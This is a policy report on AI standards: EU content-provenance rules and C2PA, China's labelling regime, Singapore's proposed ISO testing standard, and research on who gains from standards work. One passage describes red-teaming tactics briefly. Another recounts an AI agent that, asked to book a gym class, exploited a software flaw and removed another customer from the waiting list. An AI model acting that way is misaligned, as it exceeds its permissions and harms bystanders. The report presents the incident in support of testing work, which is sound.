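About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade each country's authority that its own method is good enough. A company that sells across the EU therefore has a strong reason to sign, even though signing doesn't give it a presumption of conformity.

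### Does the code favour C2PA?

The final text of *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) names no provenance specification. It requires most images, audio and video to carry both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, with a time stamp where possible. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concluded that only C2PA's technology meets the metadata requirements. IPTC publishes guidance on C2PA for newsrooms, so it knows the specification well but also has an interest in its success.

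The text of the code supports IPTC's reading. It tells signatories to adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, and it acknowledges that signed metadata is the only kind of marking that has them. It also requires AI systems to preserve existing metadata that they can recognise under open standards, as far as technically feasible. The March draft didn't mention open standards in that clause. A rival format could still qualify once it was established.

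C2PA did not need ISO's approval for any of this. Its first version was more than four years old when the code came out, and companies including Adobe, Leica and Sony had already built it into products. The standard also suited the law better than ISO/IEC 42001 had, because a signed statement that a picture is artificial fits Article 50 quite well.

The coalition's success was still limited, because successive drafts required less and less of what makes Content Credentials distinctive.

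| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory content of the signed record | Where the content came from and what the AI did to it | Whether AI generated or altered it, an identifier, and how to reach a detector | Whether AI generated or altered it |
| Further editing history | Details not settled | Optional | Optional |
| Watermark | Required | Required, plus a second one that anyone can read | Required, with exceptions; a public pointer to the right detector is one of several options |
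| Fingerprinting or logging of output | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |

The code therefore does not require a full history of the flood picture, including which camera took it and how it was cropped. A company can meet the rule on metadata with a single signed statement.

It is hard to say how much the coalition's members contributed to this result. The first draft included signed metadata, and the chairs reported that respondents to the consultation most often recommended combining marking methods. C2PA members had good reason to recommend combining methods, but so did anyone who knew that metadata gets lost and watermarks raise false alarms.

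The code gives companies more choice on watermarks, for which no common standard exists. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together in some way, for example through a shared service. They must also show "low error rates", but the code sets no maximum, so it is unclear whether a detector like the newsroom's is good enough.

A related specification could also gain legal use. According to IPTC, the Commission is assessing a format that lets publishers use Content Credentials to refuse AI training on their work, and a final list of accepted formats should come out in late 2026. The coalition notes that this format is not part of its specification.

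### What one advocacy group obtained

WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, is a General member of C2PA and took part in the work on the code. Its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) proposed exact changes to the March draft, so readers can compare them with the final text.

| Request in April 2026 | Final code |
|---|---|
| Keep personal information out of signed metadata by default | Largely adopted for the optional extra information |
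| Make information about AI tools and operations compulsory | Optional |
| Keep a marking rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Developers are encouraged to build in watermarks |
| Publish summaries of compliance and test results | Authorities can request the documents; no duty to publish |

The first row is some of the clearest evidence of influence on any European AI text. In March, the European Commission (2026) released a second draft whose clause on signed metadata contained nothing about privacy. WITNESS proposed allowing user-related data only where it was "strictly necessary" or the user had chosen to include it. The final clause has almost the same two conditions. Other participants may have asked for the same protection, but the timing and wording suggest the change came from WITNESS.

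WITNESS mostly failed when its requests would have cost companies more. The gap for open-weight models is serious, because someone who runs such a model at home to make disinformation may have no duty to mark it. WITNESS acknowledged that a rule would be hard to implement and suggested dividing the work among developers, people who adapt the models and the sites that host them.

### China's compulsory labels

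In China the state chose the format and made it compulsory. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI content, with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, for the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, 11 months before Article 50. Companies could contribute to the standard through the national committee on cybersecurity standards, but they have to follow it, whereas companies in Europe can choose not to sign the code.

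The Chinese standard requires two labels. The first is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture. The second is in the metadata and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also don't require a digital signature, so someone who knows how to edit metadata could change the provider's name, and readers might not be able to tell.

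China is stricter with platforms, which must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI content. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. If platforms strip strong labels on upload, a weaker label that every platform has to check for may reach more people.

Identifying the provider also makes it easier for the Chinese state to trace content. A user can ask for output without a visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Phone makers such as Huawei and vivo, both General members of C2PA, may need to support the Chinese format at home and Content Credentials abroad.

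### Who earns money from provenance

Camera makers gain because provenance standards give news agencies a reason to buy new equipment. Canon, Fujifilm, Leica and Nikon are General members of C2PA, and Sony helps to run it. The EU code doesn't require photographs to be signed, so the benefit will depend on whether editors come to expect signed pictures.

Adobe's position is probably stronger because the company makes both editing software and an AI image generator. Its programs can keep a picture's history from one step to the next, which gives a newsroom some reason to use them throughout. Competitors can implement the same specification for free, so Adobe's advantage comes mostly from having started early.

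Certificate issuers have the most direct interest in signatures, because every AI company that signs its output needs a certificate, even if no one checks the signature. DigiCert, SSL, TrustAsia and Cybertrust Japan pay for General membership, and GlobalSign and Sectigo are Contributors. Watermark sellers such as Digimarc and Imatag have also joined the coalition, and the code's second compulsory mark gives them a larger market.

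Platforms gain mainly because the code doesn't oblige them to preserve provenance records when users upload content. Yet Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok help govern a specification that works only if those records survive an upload. Google and Meta also develop AI models, and in that role they have duties to mark content.

The number of users is uncertain. In February 2026 the coalition reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Its membership page lists only several hundred organisations, so most of the 6,000 must be affiliates. The figure also doesn't show how many pictures reach readers with their Content Credentials intact.

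### Privacy, cost and the trust list

A record that proves where a picture came from can also expose the person who took it. A time and a location could be enough for the police to identify someone who filmed them at a protest. The coalition responds that Content Credentials are "opt-in" and that a photographer can sign a picture without giving a name.

That is a good answer as long as unsigned pictures remain normal. WITNESS warned the drafters of the code that labelling only some content would create a bias towards it. If editors start to distrust pictures without a record, the person at the protest will have to choose between staying safe and being believed.

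Cost is a smaller objection for software developers. Anyone can read the specification, Contributors pay nothing, and the coalition argues that building on established technology makes Content Credentials easy to adopt. Certificates and secure storage for keys still cost money. The EU code makes some allowance for this by not requiring a company to protect the signing key where that is impossible, for example when the AI runs on a user's own computer.

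The trust list is a harder problem. Without one, a fraudster could create a certificate in the BBC's name and sign anything with it. But a small camera maker or a local newspaper that can't get a certificate from a listed issuer may produce valid signatures that readers' software reports as unknown.

The coalition's charter tasked the technical group with establishing a "trust framework", and the steering committee governs the whole project. Adobe, Google, Sony and Truepic therefore help set conditions that their smaller competitors must meet. The charter commits the coalition to openness, balance and a fair hearing for objections. But under the 2025 version, only Steering members can appeal against the committee's decisions, and only over procedural errors.

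The EU code requires a signature but doesn't specify whose certificates are acceptable. An AI company could comply by using a certificate from an issuer that isn't on the coalition's list, but people who check its pictures might see a warning, while a competitor's pictures show a name.

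## Model testing standards and Singapore's proposal

Two competent teams can test the same AI model and report very different failure rates, a problem much like the undefined "low error rates" in the EU's code on AI content. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make tests of generative AI more consistent. National bodies approved the project in 2025, and a working group had prepared a draft by mid-2026.

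### Benchmarking and red teaming

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers against criteria fixed in advance. For example, a hospital could ask three chatbots the same 1,000 medical questions and count the correct answers. In red teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave, changing their approach as they learn what works. A red teamer who can't get a bank's chatbot to explain how to open an account in a false name might ask again in Malay or pose as a fraud investigator.

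Benchmarks are easier to repeat than red teaming, but they detect only the faults their designers thought to test for. Red teaming can reveal unexpected faults, though the results depend on who did the testing and how long they spent on it. Many testers use both, and they can turn a successful attack into a question in the next benchmark.

A standard can make either kind of test more consistent at four stages. At the design stage, it can require testers to state which harms they are looking for and whether they are testing a model alone or the finished product with its filters. It can set sampling rules for which prompts to use and how many times to try each one. It can define how to score an answer that begins with a refusal but then gives half the forbidden instructions. And it can require a report detailed enough for another team to repeat the test.

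### One model, two failure rates

Suppose a bank will only buy a chatbot that gives harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts. Two testing firms use the same 200 prompts, but the first sends each prompt once, while the second sends each prompt five times and counts it as a failure if any of the five answers is harmful.

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, the first firm should find about 10 failures. For the second firm, the chance that all five answers to a prompt are harmless is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so it should find failures on the other 23% of prompts, or about 45.

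| Test | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one attempt each | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 200 prompts, five attempts each | 45 | 22.5% | 17.3% to 28.8% |
| 40 prompts, one attempt each | 2 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |

The confidence interval, calculated here with Wilson's formula, shows how much chance could have affected the result. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

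The chatbot passes the first test, which measures what happens when someone asks once, and fails the second, which measures what happens when someone keeps trying. Neither firm has made a mistake. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because some prompts work almost every time and others never do. In the last row, the measured failure rate is still 5%, but with only 40 prompts, the true rate could easily be above the bank's limit.

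These intervals also assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the harmful requests the chatbot will receive. Red teamers choose prompts they expect to work, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often the bank's customers will see harmful responses.

The proposal for Part 8 would allow all three tests. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, the standard will describe what a good assessment must achieve but will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. It will also cover how to analyse, interpret and document results, which should help other teams reproduce a test. The bank can compare the two firms' results only if the firms made the same choices, but good documentation would at least show whether they did.

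### How the proposal came about

Singapore's government had built several testing tools before it went to ISO. In 2024 it launched Project Moonshot, which TechNode Global described as one of the first open-source tools to combine benchmarking and red teaming. That November the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for AI testing, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as culture and language, to look for stereotypes in language models. IMDA (2025) acknowledged that red teaming lacked a systematic method and offered the method from this exercise as a starting point for other regions.

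IMDA then ran a pilot in which testing firms examined generative AI in real use. It announced the findings on 29 May 2025 in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications*, along with a "Starter Kit" of guidance on testing. The kit was a draft open for public comment until 25 June, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

By then the international vote was over. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a record kept by Serbia's national standards body, lists 10 June 2025 as the closing date for voting on the new project. If the ballot lasted the usual 12 weeks, it opened in mid-March, before IMDA announced the pilot's findings. Singapore released the kit in January 2026. Singapore therefore came to ISO with working software and practical experience, but developed the written guidance alongside the proposal.

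The project began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's project record, in a working group that SC 42 shares with the ISO/IEC subcommittee on software engineering. Singapore hosted SC 42's plenary from 20 to 24 April 2026, the first in Southeast Asia. More than 250 experts and 35 national bodies were due to attend. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release with IMDA on the opening day, announced that Singapore "has put forward" the standard. The vote on the proposal had closed ten months earlier, though a reader of the press release could easily have thought the proposal was new.

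Part 8 will be a technical specification, not a full standard, though the press release also called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO lists it as an approved work item for which "a working group has prepared a draft". DIN still listed it at that stage in July 2026, so the committee draft and national bodies' comments were still to come.

### The people behind Part 8

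Singapore proposed the project, but others do much of the work. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* identifies Gealy, who works for the non-profit SaferAI, as the editor. Gealy also co-leads the European standard on AI risk management. Adam Leon Smith, whom SC 42 appointed under the United Kingdom's name, convenes the working group. As the proposer, Singapore may have nominated Gealy or may share the editing. Either way, it would be hard to credit Singapore alone with any particular sentence in the text.

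The proposal also draws on work by other governments. It mentions Japan's guide to red teaming and two joint tests that a network of government AI safety institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025. The tools it names include Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops benchmarks, is also contributing. SC 42 made it a liaison organisation in October 2024, which lets it take part in the work but not vote. MLCommons said it got involved because "standards are made by those in the room", and reported that Parts 2 and 3 of the series cite its benchmarks as examples.

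The citations are a small but visible gain for MLCommons because they advertise it to every tester who reads the standard. Its benchmarks were already well known, however, so the editors might have cited them even if it had not taken part. MLCommons argues that references to open benchmarks let a start-up use the same tests as a large company without paying for a licence.

### Who else writes the rules for evaluation

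Part 8 belongs to a series that SC 42 started in October 2024 with two parts. The table covers the parts most directly about testing methods.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Editor or lead | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Probably Jonghong Jeon (South Korea), who edited an earlier project on the subject | At publication stage in late 2025 |
| 3 | Checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose | Raghavendra Bhat of Intel (India), as co-editor | At publication stage in late 2025 |
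| 7 | Red teaming for all types of AI | ETRI, a South Korean research institute | Registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Testing generative AI that takes and produces text | James Gealy of SaferAI | Working group draft in mid-2026 |

Parts 7 and 8 both cover red teaming. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes general guidance on planning, running and reporting red teaming exercises for any technology. Part 8 also covers benchmarks, but it limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, so a team that follows it would not check whether someone had tampered with the training data.

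The European drafts on accuracy and robustness are instead meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, which also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. For a tool that ranks job applicants, accuracy is how often the ranking is right, and robustness is whether it stays right when a CV contains a typo or has an unusual layout.

One of those drafts, ISO/IEC 23282 on the accuracy of language systems, matters to both projects. Under the proposal, Part 8 will rely on it through normative references, which users of the standard have to follow. A scoring rule in ISO/IEC 23282 could therefore affect both how a European company shows compliance with the law and how a tester in Singapore checks a chatbot. An organisation with time for only one of these groups might achieve more by working on ISO/IEC 23282 than on Part 8.

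Government institutes write rules less formally, through guides, software and the tests they choose to run. In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the NIST centre that also runs the American initiative on agents, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. The institutes can change a method without waiting for a committee. But they depend on developers for access, and a company can try to limit what they examine or when.

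The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies that sign the chapter agree to test these models for dangers including loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

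### Which rules reach the most capable models

A developer could use Part 8 to test its most capable model, but would not have to. The European accuracy standards will apply to that model only indirectly, for example when a company builds a hiring tool on it. The company would then have to show that the tool ranks applicants accurately, but not that the underlying model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

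| Rules or tests | What they cover | Do they reach the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 8 | Generative AI for text | Only if a developer or customer chooses to apply them |
| European accuracy and robustness drafts | High-risk systems | Only as part of such a system |
| Tests by government institutes | Models that developers make available | Yes, mostly by agreement |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Models with systemic risk, in its safety chapter | Yes, for companies that sign it |

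The code has the strongest legal backing of the four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act, which requires providers of these models to evaluate them. The Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but leaves much of the method to the company, which Part 8 could help fill in. If the Commission came to regard Part 8's rules on sampling and reporting as good practice, a document that Singapore proposed could influence how companies test the most capable models sold in Europe. No such link exists yet, and it would cover only part of the problem, because some of the most serious risks arise when a model uses tools rather than when it produces text.

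### What Singapore gains

At ISO, Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. But a small country is more likely to be short of experts, so it probably gains more from the head start that comes with proposing a standard. Singapore helped make chatbots and prompt-based attacks the focus of Part 8, and a proposer from another country might have begun with images or agents.

Hosting the plenary also brought Singapore another kind of attention. On 21 April 2026, IMDA officials moderated panels with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and NIST, according to *AI Assurance Exchange* by the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that works with companies on AI testing. Singapore also organised standards training with ANSI for its Southeast Asian neighbours, which may bring it allies in later votes. These efforts fit Singapore's national road map for 2035, which names AI among the areas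 in which it wants to help develop international standards (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore unveils road map to help develop international business standards and conformance*).

The commercial gain is easiest to see in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* checks testing firms against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, charges no fee and requires a commitment to do business in Singapore. In October 2026 it accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. If Part 8 resembles the kit, these firms could offer tests to an international standard without changing much.

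But accreditation lasts only a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so a buyer should ask which ones. The programme also doesn't depend on ISO, and Singapore could have accredited the same firms against the same kit without proposing a standard. Any business they gain from accreditation therefore doesn't result from taking part in SC 42.

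Nobody can yet show that Singapore's tools changed the international text, because the draft is not public. Companies abroad also can't follow the standard until it exists. Better evidence may come when ISO publishes Part 8. If Part 8 includes a scoring or reporting procedure that appeared first in the Starter Kit and is not in Part 7 or ISO/IEC 23282, that would suggest Singapore influenced the text. General advice to document tests carefully would not, because every other drafter would have wanted it too.

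### Do standards come too late?

The main objection to testing standards is that the technology changes before a committee finishes writing them. Part 8 is some evidence for this. Its proposal, which went to national bodies in early 2025, covers only systems that take in text and produce text. Singapore launched a second kit for testing AI agents on 14 October 2026, before SC 42 had finished Part 8.

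At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class. The agent discovered a flaw in the gym's software and took another customer off the waiting list. A tester who read only the agent's final message might have seen a confirmation and marked the task as a success. With the new kit, testers examine the whole process, including the tools an agent used, the information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecommunications company Singtel, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

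*Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Singapore's officials have answered the objection by calling for standards work to start earlier. This could save time, but a committee that starts before testers have much experience may write a method into the standard that doesn't work. Part 8 went to a vote before IMDA had finished its own guidance.

Another response is to do more of the work before a formal project begins. Speakers at the April event discussed testing initiatives that could inform later standards. Two examples are Singapore's pilot and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for trying out tests on AI products in use. Testers can change a pilot in weeks, and the results give the committee evidence to work from. This favours governments and companies that can afford to run pilots, because their results are the ones that reach the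 committee.

The drafters can also avoid details that will soon be out of date. This is probably the best defence of the decision not to set a minimum number of prompts, because a number that suits a simple chatbot might be far too low for a system with thousands of uses. But because of that flexibility, the bank in the example receives two reports it can't compare. A standard could avoid much of this problem without setting a minimum by requiring every tester to report the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the scoring rule and a confidence interval.

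Those requirements would go out of date slowly, because a sample of 40 leaves as much uncertainty when testing an agent, or whatever comes next, as when testing a chatbot. The scope of Part 8 will become outdated sooner. Unless SC 42 widens it, a firm that tests agents could use the rules on sampling and reporting but would need other guidance, such as Singapore's newer kit, to check what the agent did.

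## What studies of earlier standards show about taking part

Singapore's draft is still private, but older internet and mobile phone standards have public drafts, attendance lists and patent records. Studies of them suggest that taking part often brings influence and sometimes money. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from taking part, because the firms that attend most also tend to be strong in other ways.

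### Why attendance and success go together

Suppose 50 strong firms and 50 weak ones each want a standard to include their technology. A strong firm has a 50% chance of success and a weak firm a 10% chance, whether or not they go to the meetings. Strong firms can spare staff more easily, so 40 of them attend, compared with only 10 of the weak ones.

| | Strong firms | Weak firms | Expected successes | Success rate |
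|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | 40 | 10 | 21 | 42% |
| Stay away | 10 | 40 | 9 | 18% |

In this example, attendance appears to more than double the chance of success even though it has no effect, a problem researchers call selection.

One remedy is to compare firms of similar size and research spending, but this accounts only for strengths that researchers can measure. A better one is to find an event that changed how visible or active a participant was for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, but such events are rare.

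Firms also choose committees for reasons that have little to do with the text of the standard. Bar and Leiponen (2014) found in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* that mobile telecommunications companies contributed partly to improve their position in a network of cooperating firms. A company that attends for this reason may already be good at winning allies, and that skill could help it whatever happens in the meetings.

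### Hidden names at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Some of the most convincing evidence on influence comes from a clerical accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) studied in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* Anyone can propose an IETF standard by submitting a draft, and the IETF announced each draft by email with a list of its authors. From 1999, clerical staff sometimes replaced some of the names with "et al.", mostly in the rush before a meeting.

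The two researchers looked at 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003 to see what happened when the missing name belonged to someone who had chaired an IETF working group, a role roughly like a journal editor's.

Drafts submitted in a rush may be worse than others, so comparing chairs' drafts with and without the names wouldn't be enough. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore also measured how much publication rates fell when the announcement hid the names of less prominent authors. The table shows the rates implied by their simplest estimate.

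| Authors | Names visible | Names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |

Hiding a chair's name reduced a draft's chances by 6.6 percentage points more than hiding an ordinary author's name. Chairs had an advantage of 10.1 points when all the names were visible, so about two-thirds of that advantage came from the name in the email. The 2011 published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

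This is a large effect for such a small change, since readers could find every author's name on the first page of the draft. People probably couldn't give every draft their attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, or more than 1,800 pages in total. Chairs' drafts drew discussion on more mailing lists and went through more revisions, but most of this advantage disappeared when the email left out the chair's name.

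The estimate is based on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair. When Simcoe and Waguespack accounted for how many documents the authors had already published, the separate effect of a chair's name almost vanished, while the effect of a hidden publication record remained. Readers may therefore have responded more to a good record than to a title. The researchers tentatively concluded that this was a reasonable way to choose what to read, because they found no clear sign that chairs' published documents were worse than other people's.

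Authors' names made no difference to the 1,326 drafts that were already part of a working group's programme. These drafts had a 47% chance of publication, against 7% for the others, and received more attention whoever wrote them. Among them, chairs' drafts were still 18 percentage points more likely to be published, but the gap shrank to one point after the researchers accounted for authors' past publications, draft length and other differences. Anyone who simply compared chairs with other authors would have wrongly attributed nearly all of the gap to the post of chair.

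Formal openness therefore doesn't guarantee that newcomers will be heard. In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, an ethnographic study based on observing how people behave at the IETF, Cath (2026) similarly found that the group's cultural practices undermine its commitment to openness, even though power there does not work through formal exclusion.

### Alliances outside the committee

A company can also build support before a committee meets. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied firms in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where several standards bodies jointly develop mobile phone standards. Firms that took part in outside technical consortia contributed more to new specifications in 3GPP's committees. Once a firm was central to those committees, it could further influence the outcome by requesting changes to specifications already under way.

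Leiponen followed the firms over several years, which gives better evidence than data from a single point in time. But a firm may join a consortium because it already plans to promote a technology, and its later contributions would then be due partly to that plan and partly to its membership.

Consortia may also affect what their members invent. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) examined 32 mobile technology consortia between 2000 and 2005. Firms connected through these consortia were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents for the same mobile standard. This could mean that members coordinated their research, but firms already working on similar problems would also be likely to join the same consortium and cite each other.

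### Essential patents in mobile phones

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can make a product that follows the standard without using the patented invention. The owner can charge every manufacturer a fee or trade the patent for access to other companies' inventions. Most formal standards bodies, like ISO and IEC, expect owners to license these patents on reasonable terms.

A patent might get into a standard because the invention is good or because its owner helps write the standard. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims in compatibility*, examined both explanations for W-CDMA, the most successful third-generation mobile phone standard. They compared 752 US patents that companies had claimed as essential with 9,562 others chosen at random from the same period and technical fields.

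They judged each patent's technical value by how often later patents cited it, adjusted for its age. They measured participation by how many 3GPP projects the patent's owner had supported. Both factors mattered, but participation mattered more. The figures below come from their estimate that also accounts for the owner's size and research spending. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread.

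| Increase of one standard deviation in | Roughly equal to | Change in the odds of a claim that the patent is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Twice the average for patents of that year | 34% higher |
| Projects supported by the owner | 11 projects | 76% higher |

The researchers reached the same conclusion when they instead used the owner's voting weight in the European body ETSI. But ETSI gives more votes to companies with higher telecommunications revenue, so this measure partly reflects company size.

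Qualcomm is an exception. It owned 208 of the 752 patents, more than any other company, although it wasn't actively participating when the standards body chose the basic technology. Later patents cited Qualcomm's about three times as often as the average. Qualcomm had developed the technology W-CDMA relied on, so other companies had reason to include it in the standard without Qualcomm persuading them in committee.

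A more serious weakness is that owners decide for themselves which patents to call essential. Pollock (2006), in *3G Cellular Standards and Patents (and Transaction Costs)*, reproduced the results of a panel of experts who spent about an hour on each claimed invention. They judged 30 of Qualcomm's 279 inventions for W-CDMA essential, 34 of Ericsson's 129 and 40 of Nokia's 94. This was only a preliminary check, but it suggests that companies claim far more essential patents than they have. If active participants declare more patents, that could be because they have more in the standard or because they claim more freely.

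These patents can still be worth a lot of money. Bekkers and colleagues cite an estimate that a phone maker with no patents to trade paid about 12% of a phone's wholesale price in licence fees, while one with a strong collection typically paid about 8%. On 10 million phones at €200 each, the difference is €80 million. But much of that is a return on research, which the company would have had to pay for whether or not it sent anyone to a committee.

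Patent owners may also face legal costs. According to slides by Bekkers, a patent declared essential has a 15.9% chance of a lawsuit within 20 years, compared with 2.9% for similar patents.

### Patents filed just before a meeting

Patent applications show one way attending meetings might help companies. *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) found that many companies applied for patents of low technical merit just before a meeting, then sent the inventors to negotiate the technology into the standard. Their earlier working paper, *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards* (2013), covers 77 meetings on W-CDMA and its successor, LTE, with 939 participants. The table shows how many patents companies filed each week and later claimed as essential.

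| When the company filed | All patents | Inventor attended the meeting | Company took no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before a meeting | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| During a meeting | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Other times | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Inventors who attended a meeting filed more than three times as many of these patents in the week before it as at other times. Companies that took no part hardly changed their filings that week but doubled them during the meeting, perhaps because they could read the documents others had submitted.

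The researchers also looked at 14,524 US patents and applications by people who had attended at least one meeting. The odds that an owner would later claim an application as essential were about 70% higher if it was filed in the week before a meeting. Filing during a meeting made no clear difference.

Part of the rush has an innocent explanation. In many countries, an inventor who presents an idea publicly before applying for a patent can lose the right to one, so a careful company applies before the meeting. But this doesn't easily explain why the patents from these periods had considerably lower technical value. Kang and Bekkers concluded that such patents benefited their owners and imposed unnecessary costs on the public. Rushing to apply before meetings was most common among companies that made products as well as technology, and among those that had led the previous generation of mobile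 standards.

### Start-ups and established firms

Going to meetings may benefit a company even if none of its proposals make it into the standard. *Private Benefit from Public Good?* (Waguespack and Fleming, 2005) compared American information technology start-ups that took part in the IETF with others that did not. Participants generally went public or were acquired sooner, unless they had strong intellectual property protection. It made little difference whether a start-up hired engineers who already knew the IETF or developed its own.

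The two researchers later separated the possible reasons in *Scanning the Commons?* (2009). They found that simply attending meetings had the strongest association with a listing or sale. Among start-ups that attended often, holding a leadership post was also linked to these outcomes. Winning the IETF's endorsement for the company's own technology made no significant difference once they accounted for attendance.

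That result suggests start-ups gained more from what they learned and whom they met than from winning arguments about the text. For example, a future buyer might first notice a start-up's engineers at a meeting, or the engineers might learn which products larger companies were planning.

Selection is a particular concern here because good investors choose promising start-ups and may also tell them to attend. The researchers tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company attends but should not otherwise affect its success. A meeting's distance from a company's office could serve as one if location had no other effect on the business. The results held up in these tests, though no test can prove that such a factor affects success only through attendance. A listing or sale is also a narrow measure of success, since a start-up can be profitable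 for years without either.

There is some evidence for established companies too. The economists Paul Wakke, Knut Blind and Florian Ramel found a positive relation between German firms' work on formal standards committees and their business performance. Their study is closer to JTC 21's work than the research on start-ups is, because DIN and similar bodies write many standards that contain no patents. But profitable firms can more easily afford to send experts, so the relation does not show how much a firm would gain by joining another committee.

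### Commercial conflict and delay

Participation can also slow a standard down. In *Standard Setting Committees*, the economist Timothy Simcoe linked a slowdown at the IETF between 1993 and 2003 to the growth of commercial interest in the internet. When two companies have built products around different designs, each has a reason to keep arguing, because the loser may have to rebuild its product.

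Simcoe compared IETF documents that set standards with those the IETF published only for information. Companies have less reason to fight over the informational documents, but general problems such as a growing workload should affect both kinds. The comparison therefore helps separate the effects of conflict from those of overload, although standards may also have become technically harder to write during those years.

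Conflict could have helped delay the AI Act's standards in the same way. But there is no similar comparison for JTC 21, and the shortage of experienced drafters would have caused delays even if everyone had agreed.

### The vote on Microsoft's document format

National votes are another way to influence a standard. In 2007 and 2008, supporters and opponents of Microsoft's Office Open XML, the format behind Word's .docx files, campaigned for votes in dozens of countries. Ecma International, an industry standards association, had adopted the format and submitted the specification, about 6,000 pages long, to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval. ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments wanted to store their files in an open standard.

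Shortly before the first vote closed on 2 September 2007, about ten countries changed from observers to participating members of the joint ISO and IEC committee, so their votes counted towards the two-thirds majority. Most of them voted yes.

Similarly, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the committee of Sweden's national body, SIS, just before the vote, which went 25 to 6 in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part, an offer the company later called a mistake. SIS annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

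The format narrowly failed one of the two conditions for approval and clearly failed the other.

| Condition | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | No more than 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

A yes vote from Sweden would not have changed the first result. It would have raised support among participating members to 18 of 33, or 55%, and left the share of votes against just above the limit.

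National bodies sent thousands of comments, many of them duplicates, with their first votes on Microsoft's Office Open XML document format. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about 1,000 proposed responses, and settled most of them without individual discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. Several did, including the United Kingdom and Norway, and the format passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

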